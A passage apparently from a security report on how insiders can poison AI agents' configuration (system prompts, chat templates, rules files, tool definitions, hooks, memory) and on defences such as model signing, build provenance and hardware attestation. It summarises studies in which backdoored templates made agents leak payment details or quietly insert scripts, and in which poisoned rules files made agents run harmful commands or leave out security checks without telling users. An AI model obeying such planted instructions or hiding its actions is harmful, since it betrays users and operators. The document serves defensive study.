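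Some configuration is text that the model reads, and the model may or may not follow a malicious instruction in it. The harness carries out other configuration directly, such as a command to run at start-up, so a model that is better at resisting malicious instructions does not protect against malicious settings of this kind.

| Part | What it does | Who can normally edit it | Who checks a change |
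| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Gives the model its standing instructions | Developers who maintain the agent | A colleague, if the company requires it |
| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the exact text the model processes | Whoever packages the model file | Often nobody |
| Rules and instruction files | Tell a coding agent how to work on a project | Anyone who can commit changes to the project | Code reviewers |
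| Tool definitions | Describe each tool and how to start it | The tool's supplier and project contributors | The user, sometimes only at first use |
| Start-up hooks | Run commands at fixed points, such as when the agent starts | Project contributors, or the user for personal settings | Code reviewers for shared settings, nobody for personal ones |
| Permission settings | Decide which actions need approval | The same people, unless an administrator locks them | The same as for hooks |

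Even where reviewers exist, they may not check configuration closely. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, say that developers see project configuration as metadata, so it rarely gets the scrutiny that code gets. They say an insider, or one compromised developer account, could spread malicious settings to a whole team.

### System prompts

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, studied an attacker who can rewrite the system prompt but cannot change the model or control most of what users type. They call a prompt $s^p$ poisoned, relative to the original $s^t$, under this condition:

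$$\exists\, s^p, X \;\text{ such that }\; \forall x \in X:\; f(s^p, x) \neq f(s^t, x)$$

Here $X$ is a set of user requests and $f$ is the model's answer. The condition is too broad to identify an attack, because a developer who corrects a payment rule also changes the answers to some requests.

Guo and Cai tried several ways of poisoning the prompt on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. A direct instruction, such as to give every email a higher spam score, succeeded on all the models and all five tasks. False worked examples mostly affected requests that resembled them, and did more damage when the model could see earlier exchanges.

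The method hardest for a reviewer to catch used worked examples with correct answers but faulty reasoning. One example correctly compared two decimals using a rule that fails on other numbers. A reviewer who checked only the answers would have approved it. The method worked best on models without built-in step-by-step reasoning and poorly on the smaller DeepSeek-R1. In the payment agent's prompt, the equivalent might be an example in which the agent correctly pays a supplier, but does so because an email confirmed the account.

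Asking the model to reason step by step did not undo the effect of the faulty examples, but spelling out the correct steps did on the arithmetic task. Guo and Cai grade each attack on a three-level scale and give no success rates, and the models they tested are now old. The study is therefore better evidence that these methods can work than of how often they would work today.

The attacker in these demonstrations first has to break into the software, intercept its traffic or distribute a poisoned application, but the developer who maintains the prompt can edit it directly. The Grok incident showed that a review process helps only if nobody can bypass it.

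### Chat templates shipped with models

A chat template is a small program that comes with a model and runs before every answer. GGUF, a popular file format for models that people run on their own machines, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Volunteers produce many of these files by compressing a developer's original release, so several people may handle the template before it reaches the user.

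Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, planted a backdoor in the template and left the weights alone. If $C$ is the original template and $m$ is the conversation, the altered template $C'$ works like this:

$$C'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi \text{ followed by } C(m) & \text{if } \tau \text{ occurs in } m_u, \\ C(m) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the trigger, $m_u$ is the latest user message and $\pi$ is the hidden instruction. If the trigger is present, the model receives the hidden instruction before the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, it receives exactly the same text as before. The change adds fewer than ten lines to a program that may have hundreds.

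The trigger cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% across eighteen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. A second backdoor made models include the attacker's web address in their replies. On average, it succeeded 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. No model produced the address without both the altered template and the trigger.

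Fogel and colleagues then ran the attack on two sets of agent tasks, 3,868 runs in all. On AgentDojo, the triggered agent carried out the attacker's task in 60.9% of runs with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen's lower rate is not very reassuring, because in most of the failed attacks it either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, and Fogel and colleagues found no sign that it was refusing.

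The benchmarks include defences that mark off untrusted text or warn the model about it. Most made little or no difference, because the hidden instruction comes from the template and looks like the operator's own. One defence cut the attack success rate against Mistral on the other benchmark from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

The attack also worked in two real agent programs. In four triggered trials with Browser-use, the agent sent a test shopper's name, address and card details to the researchers' server when it reached the checkout, then completed the purchase as usual. In five trials with OpenHands, a coding agent, the agent added a script from the researchers' address to a web application without mentioning it. The number of trials was small, but the agents behaved normally in the untriggered ones.

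Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned files to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, and its scanners raised no warning. The scanners look for malware and unsafe file contents, but a template is plain text with ordinary program logic. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models locally, had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

A template is much easier to inspect than billions of weights, because a company can extract it and compare it line by line with the original developer's published version. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this but consider the method impractical at scale, because many companies customise their templates and the comparison would flag every customisation. That seems too pessimistic for a manufacturer with one agent, where a colleague could approve the template once and then check only later changes.

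They also describe a scanner that looks for the typical structure of a template backdoor. It would have caught both poisoned files they checked, but they give no false-alarm rate and say an attacker who expected the scan could disguise the code. An engineer who prepares the company's model file would probably expect the scan.

### Rules and instruction files

Coding agents read instruction files from a project's folder at the start of a session. Developers share these files within teams and copy them from the internet. In March 2025, researchers at the security company Pillar Security showed that such a file can contain instructions written in invisible Unicode characters, which people cannot see but the model still reads (Karliner, 2025, *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*). When they asked the code editor Cursor for a simple web page, it added a script from an outside site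 and did not mention the script in its reply. They showed the same attack on GitHub Copilot.

The characters were also invisible on the page where GitHub users review proposed changes, so a careful reviewer would have missed them. Cursor and GitHub both replied that users were responsible for what they accept. On 1 May, however, GitHub announced that its website now warns users when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning does not detect malicious instructions written in ordinary, visible text, which a trusted colleague could add to a long rules file.

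Karliner's demonstration gives no success rate, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured how often a poisoned rules file makes a coding editor run a harmful command. They wrote 314 malicious instructions and tested them on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both set to run commands without asking. When Cursor was set to select the model automatically, 66.9% to 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project.

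| Editor | Model | Success on one project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The same model was noticeably safer in Copilot than in Cursor, so the result depends on the harness as well as the model. Liu and colleagues counted partly executed commands as successes, but a manual check found that about 90% of the successes ran in full. Changing the user's request made little difference, and 15 to 19 of 20 attacks succeeded for each of the five requests tested. The wording of the malicious instruction mattered far more. Of two versions with less persuasive framing, one failed in all 20 attempts and the other succeeded once in 20. An insider who uses the same editor at work can test different wordings until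 one succeeds.

Newer agents did much better in a study with a subtler goal. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) include an insider among the people who might plant the memory file. In these files, they told agents to leave out security checks and presented this as good engineering practice. They gave 36 programming tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 5.5, and to OpenCode, running Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

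The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no pattern. In 30 of 204 comparisons, only one of the two versions of the code was secure, and in 15 of those it was the version written without the file. But each agent did each task only once per condition, and the researchers could not distinguish a change of fewer than six tasks from chance. For 36 tasks, six is about 17 percentage points, so a real drop of 10 points could have gone unnoticed. The results also do not directly update Liu and colleagues' figures, because the researchers asked for missing checks, not harmful commands.

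It did find a large difference in what the agents told their users. Claude Code named the instruction file in about two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode seldom did, even when its reasoning described the file as an attack. Only four of the 18 sessions with such reasoning mentioned the file in the final message. Noticing the attack did not reliably protect the code either. Compared with the run without the file, three of the 18 sessions produced less secure code and two produced more secure code. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) similarly found that adding security rules to the prompt produced more warnings but did not consistently reduce successful attacks, since agents often gave the warning during or after the harmful step.

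*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes rules that make an agent add a software package of the attacker's choice to its code. *Poisoned Skills* (2026) examines skill files, which are reusable instructions that some harnesses copy into the system prompt. It finds that the most susceptible model was about five times as vulnerable as the least susceptible, so operators cannot assume that a result for one model applies to the model they use.

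### Tools that change after approval

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A configuration file lists each tool server and the command that starts it, and the user approves the server before it first runs. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found that Cursor attached this approval to the server's name and ignored the command. Someone could add a harmless entry to a shared project, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace the command. Each time the colleague opened the project, Cursor would run the new command without asking.

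According to Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), the attacker could make the change in a shared repository or directly on the victim's machine. Either would be easy for a member of the same team. The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The researchers tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request.

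That fix covers the entry in the user's configuration file. The tool's server also sends the model a description of what the tool does, which the server's owner can change later. *ETDI* (2025) calls a malicious change after approval a "rug pull". According to *MCP-38* (2026), MCP clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. At the manufacturer, whoever runs the server for the transfer tool could rewrite its description overnight, and the payment agent would load the new text the next morning.

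Asking the user for approval again helps only if the screen shows what the model will receive. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines tool descriptions that contain invisible characters, so the model receives more text than the user sees and approves. An approval screen could prevent this by displaying or rejecting the hidden characters.

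### Start-up hooks and permission settings

Donenfeld and Vanunu, also at Check Point, found three flaws in how Claude Code handled settings stored in a project. Anyone who can commit to the project can edit these settings, and every colleague who downloads the project gets the edited settings.

- A hook could run a command as soon as the agent started. The user saw a general question about trusting the folder, but no warning that a particular command would run.
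- Project settings could approve the project's own tool servers in advance. Their start-up commands then ran before the user had answered the question about trust.
- A setting could redirect the agent's traffic to another server. This exposed the user's access key, again before the user had answered. The researchers showed that such a key could also unlock files shared by the user's team.

In the second case, the project contained both the file that needed approval and the setting that granted it, so an insider with write access to the project could in effect approve the file too.

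Anthropic fixed the flaws in August, September and December 2025. It made the warning more explicit, blocked tool servers until the user approves them, and delayed all network requests until the user trusts the folder. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes such flaws as fixable in any one product but likely to recur, because current agents all read configuration from ordinary files.

The fixes still depend on the user's answer. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* criticises a later version of Claude Code's trust question because it omits what the user is permitting. Once the user agrees, three kinds of project setting can start programs. A developer might well hesitate over a stranger's project but will almost certainly trust the company's own, which is where an insider would make the change.

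Permission settings can also restrain an agent, but only if someone sets them. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and found that the harness had a built-in control to enforce only about 4% to 16% of their security rules, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule. For example, a control can block one exact command whatever the model decides, but none can enforce a ban on committing secrets, because the controls can't detect whether text is a secret.

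Yan's method found about two thirds of the security rules in a sample of files, so the percentages apply to rules with typical wording. They also count available controls that developers may not have switched on. For the remaining rules, protection depends on the model obeying a sentence in the file, unless someone writes an extra check. An insider who can edit the file can delete that sentence or add an exception.

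### MemoryTrap

Cisco's demonstration on Claude Code in 2026, known as MemoryTrap, combined several of these routes. As Cisco describes it, the user asked the agent to set up a project and approved the installation of its software packages. One package ran a script that changed three things on the user's machine:

- the memory files of every project, whose first 200 lines went into the system prompt;
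- the user's global hook settings, so that a hook added text to the model's context before every request;
- the start-up file of the command line, which switched the memory feature back on if the user had turned it off.

The changes survived restarts and applied to every project. When the researchers asked the altered agent where to keep an access key, it recommended putting the key in the project's source code and gave no warning. Cisco does not report how often this worked.

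Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, so the model gives them less authority. It also told Cisco that it regards the user of the machine as fully trusted, and that scripts running under the user's account can change settings and memories by design. A thief with the account's password, or an administrator who can act as the user, therefore gets the same freedom. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, the researcher Idan Habler calls the 2.1.50 change the right fix for the path he found but asks how many other tools still trust hooks and local files by default.

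### What an insider no longer needs to do

Most of these demonstrations start with an outsider, who puts much of the effort into getting a file onto the victim's machine. Fogel and colleagues' attacker has to persuade someone to download a poisoned model, and Cisco's needs a user to install an untrusted package. The manufacturer's developer, however, can commit the change to a project that colleagues already trust, and a server administrator can edit the installed copy directly.

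An insider also needs less disguise. Fogel and colleagues chose triggers that many strangers were likely to type, whereas the engineer who packages the payment agent's model could use the paper mill's name as the trigger. The developer knows which rules the agent already has and can phrase a new one to match. An insider whose job includes approving changes doesn't have to fool a reviewer.

Insiders who tamper with configuration risk being identified, which strangers mostly avoid. A shared repository normally records the date of each change and the account that made it, and configuration is short enough for an investigator to read. This may deter some insiders, but not someone using a colleague's account, and an edit made directly on the server may leave no such record.

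### Which defences researchers have tested

| Defence | Insider it can stop | Insider it cannot stop | Evidence from these studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review by a second person | A developer acting alone | A dishonest reviewer, or anyone who can load an unreviewed file | No measured detection rate; invisible text defeated the review page |
| Fresh approval after any change | A colleague who alters an approved tool | Someone the user trusts enough to approve again | Check Point confirmed that Cursor asks again |
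| Settings that are read-only while the agent runs | Someone who can act only through the agent or the user's account | The administrator who controls the files | No trial |
| Permissions enforced outside the model | Someone who can edit only text that the model reads | Someone who can edit the permissions | Yan counted the available controls but did not attack them |

Of these tests, only Check Point's test of Cursor repeated an attack after the defence was in place. It shows that the approval request appears, but not that developers read it. If an added space triggers the same request as a new command, developers may soon approve requests without reading them. Showing exactly what changed would help, as would sending the request to someone other than the developer who is waiting to continue working.

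Reviewers need the same help. Liu and colleagues wrote their malicious instructions in plain words, but nobody has measured how many a busy reviewer would catch in a long rules file. An operator could measure this by adding harmless test changes to its own review queue. Reviewers also have to check every file the harness loads, including the chat template, which may never pass through the company's code repository.

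Read-only settings would probably have stopped much of MemoryTrap. Its script ran with the user's rights, so it could not have changed hook settings owned by a separate administrator account. Locking the files matters during a session too. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) reports that some agents reload their instruction files while running, and that a malicious tool could lead Google's Gemini CLI to write new instructions into its own file. Memory is harder to lock because the agent has to write to it, which is a good reason to keep standing instructions elsewhere.

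The strongest argument is for permissions enforced outside the model, although no trial here tested them. A poisoned prompt, template or rules file can change which transfer the payment agent requests, but it cannot change a check in separate code that compares the account number with the official supplier record. Liu and colleagues turned command approval off, so their high success rates do not show how well approval works, but they warn that an agent can also write a harmful script for someone to run later. The manufacturer would need to prevent the developer who edits the prompt from also editing the approval limit. It could ask its bank to enforce the limit, so that neither the developer nor the server administrator could change it.

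## Signing and attesting model and configuration files

A bank that enforces the approval limit can block a large fraudulent transfer, but the manufacturer still needs to know that its server is running the model, template and prompt it approved. A signed list of file hashes can help show this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such lists, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced in June 2025.

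### From a folder of files to a signed release

Suppose the manufacturer keeps everything the payment agent loads in one folder. A release under OMS works as follows.

1. The signing program hashes every file in the folder. It can split very large files into pieces and hash them in parallel.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a manifest, using a fixed layout so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
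3. The release manager signs the manifest. One signature covers the whole list, and the program saves it as a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.
4. If the company uses Sigstore, a free signing service, the program also records the signature in a public log. OMS accepts ordinary signing keys too, and these need no log.
5. Before loading the model, the server checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

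In symbols, the server accepts a release only under this condition:

$$s \in A \;\;\text{and}\;\; \text{Verify}(pk_s, M, \sigma) = 1 \;\;\text{and}\;\; H(f_i) = h_i \;\text{ for every file } i$$

Here $s$ is the signer, $A$ is the company's list of trusted signers, and $pk_s$ is the signer's public key. $M$ is the manifest and $\sigma$ is the signature on it. $H(f_i)$ is the hash of the current file $i$ on the server, and $h_i$ is its hash in the manifest.

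After the release, an employee who manages the company's file store adds a line to the chat template that sends the paper mill's large payments to another account. With invented and shortened hashes, the server would find this:

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on the server | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | 7b1e | 7b1e | Match |
| Tokenizer | c940 | c940 | Match |
| Chat template | 52ad | e83f | No match |
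| System prompt | 09f6 | 09f6 | Match |

One mismatch is enough to reject the release. The employee could edit the manifest to list the new hash, but then the manifest's signature would fail verification.

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model behaves well. If the extra line was already in the template when the release manager signed, every hash would still match. In its own release process, NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors that run AI models, uses scanners to look for unsafe content and signatures to show that the published files are the ones that were reviewed.

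### What the manifest covers

A signature over the weights alone would not have revealed the altered template. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested this kind of gap on fifteen language and vision-language systems. They changed the answers users saw by altering only the code around the model and a settings file.

OMS treats the release as a unit. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation for the reference tool, the tool hashes every file in the folder by default, except those belonging to git, the version-control system. A signer can exclude other paths, and the verifier must then exclude the same ones. This option is meant for files that do not affect the model, such as a readme, but the tool does not enforce this. An engineer who sets up the release process could exclude the chat template, and signing and verification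 would then succeed regardless of what the template contained. Someone other than that engineer should approve the list of exclusions.

The agent may also load things from outside the folder, which need their own arrangements:

| Part | Where it often sits | How a signature can cover it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and tokenizer | The model folder | The default manifest |
| Chat template | The model folder, or inside the weights file | The default manifest |
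| Adapter, a small file of extra weights from fine-tuning | A folder of its own | A second manifest, or a copy in the main folder before signing |
| System prompt and approval limit | The application's code repository | A copy in the signed folder, or a signed release of the application |
| Tool definitions | The tool provider's server | The provider signs each version |
| Memory entries | A database that changes daily | Signatures on single records |

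A tool's definition can change after the user has approved it. Under ETDI, the provider would sign each version of the definition so that the agent's software can refuse any version the user has not approved. This stops an insider who can edit the definition but lacks the provider's key. It also exposes changes the provider makes to the definition, but it does not detect changes to the tool's underlying program if the definition stays the same.

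The ordinary manifest is enough for tools that come as files. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* applies OMS to agents' skill files. The signature covers the whole directory, including scripts and reference material, because an attacker could hide a harmful instruction in any file.

### Four insiders

Google (2025) estimates that signing could prevent most of the compromises shown in its diagram of how a model is made and distributed. The estimate seems reasonable for tampering in storage or in transit, but insiders at the manufacturer can act at other points in the process.

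| Insider | Does a signature alone stop them? | What else could |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File-store administrator who changes a file after signing | Yes, if the server checks every file it loads | Not needed, except against a return to an older release |
| Engineer who tampers before signing | No | A signed record of how the build service made the model |
| Release manager who holds the signing key | No | A second signer and a public log |
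| Administrator of the server that runs the check | No | Hardware attestation to a separate machine |

### Changing a file after signing

The check has to be compulsory, because someone who can alter a file can usually delete the signature next to it. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, proposes a check for KServe, a widely used system for running models on groups of servers. In its strict mode, a model does not start if a hash differs, the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. This lets an attacker who controls the file store keep the agent offline, which Kliukovkin accepts as the better outcome. A second mode, meant to help companies migrate, only raises a warning and starts the model anyway, so it gives no protection. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal when the paper appeared.

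Hashing adds almost no time if the server does it while the files download. In Kliukovkin's test, downloading 140 GB, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters, took 37 minutes. Hashing during the download changed this by less than 0.1%, while hashing afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the server had to read everything from disk again. The test used one machine with the file store beside it and left out the time to check the signature, which does not grow with the size of the model.

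Kliukovkin's design checks the files once, then leaves them on a disk that other programs on the server may share. An operator with the right permissions could change them there before the model runs, and restarting only the model program would not repeat the check.

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) narrow the gap by hashing a model after it is loaded into the memory of the graphics processor that will run it. Hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds. Their fastest method on the graphics processor was 11 to 269 times quicker, depending on the model and the hash function, which makes it practical to check a model every time it is loaded. They tested no larger model, so the time for current models is uncertain.

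Gan and Ghodsi cite the ByteDance intern as a reason to check often. But ByteDance says he interfered with the code of a training project, so any damage would have been in the model before it was signed, and checking the signature would not have revealed it.

### Putting back an older release

The file-store administrator can also restore an older, vulnerable release without invalidating any signature, which security engineers call a rollback attack. Suppose the March release of the payment agent had a template that let invoices override account numbers, and the April release fixed it. The administrator can replace the April folder with the complete March folder, which the release manager also signed.

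Kliukovkin suggests two protections. One is to write the exact hash of the approved release into the server's configuration, so that no other release can start, even one with a genuine signature. The other is to have the signature also cover the model's name and version, and to configure the server to accept only a particular version. The second also prevents someone from substituting a different model that the same person signed. Both work only if the administrator cannot edit the server's configuration.

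A server could also remember the highest version it has accepted and refuse anything lower. It would need to keep that number where the administrator cannot reset it, for example in a security chip. To return to an older release after a faulty update, a company would have to sign that release again under a higher version number. Kliukovkin leaves open how KServe should decide whether a release is recent enough.

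### Tampering before signing

An engineer who fine-tunes a model can add a backdoor before anyone signs it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from a coalition of technology companies, notes that an insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication. It recommends signing as early as possible, then signing again at publication. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs its models just before publication, so customers who check the signature learn nothing about the earlier steps.

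Build provenance is a signed record of those steps. SLSA, a framework for securing the production of software, sets out what the record should contain, and in-toto supplies a format that ties it to the hashes of particular files. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record identifies the service that did the build and lists its instructions, settings and environment, with a hash of each component it used. For the payment agent it might work like this:

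1. The engineer submits a training job to the company's build service and cannot log in to the service itself.
2. The service records the hashes of the original model, the training data and the training script.
3. It trains the model, adds the hash of the new weights and signs the record with a key that the engineer cannot use.
4. The release program refuses weights that have no such record, or whose training data has a different hash from the dataset a colleague reviewed.

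This would stop an engineer from editing the weights by hand after training, or from showing the reviewer one dataset and training on another. It would not help if the reviewer overlooked the poisoned examples. An administrator of the build service could also make the service sign a false record. An accurate record would not have stopped the Amazon Q release, but it could have helped investigators trace the change.

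*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that the highest level of the original 2021 version of SLSA addressed some of these weaknesses by calling for builds isolated from outside influence and for two people to review changes. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) argues for a gate that admits only models with verifiable records of training and release, but leaves a full trial to later work.

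Each change to a model after its release needs its own record. Matsuoka lists fine-tuners, adapter makers and people who merge or compress models among those who could add a backdoor to a clean release.

### Rebuilding a model to check it

A colleague could check a build without trusting the person who did it, by repeating it from the recorded inputs and comparing the hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tested this for quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, for example four instead of sixteen. People who run models on their own machines usually run a compressed copy, often made by someone else, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The person who compressed the model can sign the copy, but a dishonest one can sign a backdoored copy just as easily.

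Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of compressed GGUF-format models on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which contained model files. None recorded enough about the software build for someone else to repeat the compression from the record. The original weights and any calibration data were obtainable for up to 148 of them, so the missing information was mostly about how the publisher had built and run the compression program.

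Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories, all by one publisher. The information on the model pages was enough to reproduce one file. Seven matched exactly on one common type of processor once Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details. One was the number format the publisher had used for each part of the model. The other was a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it calculates $a \times b + c$. A tiny difference in rounding can change which compressed value the program picks.

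A publisher could fix this by using the setting that made different processors produce matching results, which raised a small model's perplexity by only 0.06%, a difference that could be due to chance. The publisher would also have to release the calibration data, because Liu and Tsai got different values when they recalculated it from the same text.

A successful rebuild shows that the compressed copy came from the stated original, but the original may itself be harmful. Attackers can prepare full-precision weights so that compression without tampering produces a harmful model, and a rebuild would reproduce that model exactly. Liu and Tsai say their method cannot detect this attack.

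Their result covers compression, which is quick and takes little arithmetic compared with training. Reproducing a fine-tuning run bit for bit is likely to be harder.

### The holder of the signing key

A dishonest release manager can put a genuine signature on an altered template. A thief who copies the signing key can do the same, possibly years later.

Sigstore addresses the problem of copied keys by eliminating long-lived ones. The signer logs in with an ordinary account and receives a certificate that expires quickly, and a public log called Rekor records the signature. However, a current release manager, or anyone who steals a signer's login, can still sign any file.

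If the security team watches the public log for signatures under the company's release identity, an unplanned release at two in the morning will stand out. However, the log does not block the release, and the team may miss an extra signature on a day with several planned releases. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that the log also records who signed a file but not which site distributed it. Servers without an internet connection cannot consult the public log. Kliukovkin recommends ordinary keys or certificates for them. OMS also works with a private Sigstore service, but the company then needs to monitor that service's administrators as well.

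Requiring several signatures can prevent a bad release. If $n$ people hold separate keys and the server requires valid signatures from at least $k$ of them, a bad release needs $k$ dishonest or careless signers. A good release can still go out if $n - k$ key holders are ill or have lost their keys. With three holders and a threshold of two, the release manager cannot act alone, and the company can still publish when one person is away. Raising the threshold to three protects against two dishonest holders but lets any one holder block every update.

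The arithmetic holds only if the signers act independently. If one administrator manages all three laptops, that person may be able to sign three times. A single stolen credential may also be enough, as it could have been with the AWS automation account. Signers may approve a hash without knowing which files it came from. It would be better for each signer to compute the hash separately, from a rebuild or at least from their own copy of the reviewed files. An executive who can order two employees to sign can defeat the scheme without using a key.

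### The administrator of the verifying machine

The manufacturer's server administrator can replace the checking program with one that approves every release, and so doesn't need to forge anything. Kliukovkin assumes a trustworthy server, and Gan and Ghodsi assume that the people who sign and verify are secure, so their results do not apply to this insider.

With hardware attestation, a different machine decides whether to trust the model and configuration files. A common version uses a security chip with a register that software can add to but cannot set to an arbitrary value.

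1. When the server starts, the register has a known value. Before running each program or loading each important file, the server sends its hash to the chip.
2. The chip combines that hash with the current value of the register.
3. The manufacturer's bank sends the server a random number. The chip signs the register and the random number with a key that never leaves it.
4. The bank works out what the register should contain if the server loaded only approved files, and refuses transfers if the value is different.

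The second step uses this formula, in which $r_j$ is the register after item $j$, $f_j$ is the item and $\Vert$ means joining two values together:

$$r_j = H(r_{j-1} \,\Vert\, H(f_j))$$

Each register value depends on everything loaded up to that point. If the administrator replaces the checking program, the register value changes when the server loads the replacement, and nothing loaded later can restore the approved value. The random number prevents the administrator from replaying an old response from the chip.

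The administrator could defeat this scheme by letting an untouched server answer the bank while a second server runs the altered agent, unless the bank accepts only transfers signed by a key in the attested hardware. The register also records only what the server loaded, so it will not reveal later changes to the model's working memory. Trusted execution environments, which shield a running program from the administrator, can partly protect against such changes. Gan and Ghodsi suggest using the ones built into graphics processors to protect the check itself.

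Every approved update to the model, the prompt or the operating system changes the expected value, so somebody has to maintain the list of approved values, guard it against insiders and send it to the bank. Trusted execution environments can also slow the model down, but for a company with one payment agent, maintaining the list may well be the larger burden.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. Elsewhere, it says it has started signing models in the catalogue and aims eventually to sign them all, which may refer to models from other publishers. IBM signs its Granite models and tells users which IBM identity to look for when they check the signatures. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OMS format, reports that Google was building a prototype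 for Kaggle, its model-sharing site. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes plans to let sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face check signatures when people upload models.

For years, publishers on Hugging Face could sign only the record of a change to their files. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that the site did not show users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own mark to tell whether a signature was valid. A downloader who relies on that mark has to trust the site, although a signature should also protect against insiders there.

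Signature checking lags behind signing. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but customers have to check the signature in a separate step, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. An insider who can replace a file may also be able to replace its checksum. Kliukovkin reports that enforcement is still manual where models are served. An add-on distributed by Red Hat can check signatures on KServe's underlying platform, but only for programs that an operator has labelled for checking.

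AI agents do not seem to verify software on their own before installing it. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested six models in two harnesses on installing research software, and none ran a verification command first. The most expensive model cost 70 times as much as the cheapest hosted one and did no better. The study recommends building the check into the harness, which would also suit the payment agent.

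No available count gives the share of public models with an OMS signature or the share of users who verify one, but some measure related practices. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that 33.27% of 869,437 software changes had a correct signature, and that fewer than 20% of contributors had signed any. Records of origin are scarcer for models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, 29.6% named the model they were based on and 7.1% named their training datasets. These are unsigned statements by the uploaders, so the figures give little indication of how many are true.

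CoSAI's guidance, which its governing board approved in September 2025, describes three levels of practice. A company first signs each model, then links the signatures of models that derive from one another, and finally adds signed statements about training and testing that its servers check against a policy. CoSAI tells users to check a model as close as possible to when they load it, and says that signing alone does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

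Standards for the later levels are less settled. Liu and Tsai describe a draft that an individual submitted to the IETF, which would record hashes of the original weights, the compressed copy and the compression tool. None of the specifications they examined requires a record linking the calibration data to the compressed model. Banerjee and Aarne say that the research organisation RAND's security levels for protecting weights from theft have no equivalent for protecting models from tampering. They want NIST to write voluntary frameworks with concrete technical guidance for the whole life of an AI system.

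## Proofs and formal models of what defences can guarantee

A signature can show that a model file has not changed since its release, but not that it was clean to begin with. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some models can contain backdoors that no practical scanner could detect, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

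### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In one backdoor scenario, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly and get the decision it wants. An engineer who trains a model for an employer is in the same position as the firm.

To define "undetectable", the proof compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a model $h$ and the dishonest one produces a model $\tilde{h}$ with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ gives almost the same results on both:

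$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\big| \approx 0$$

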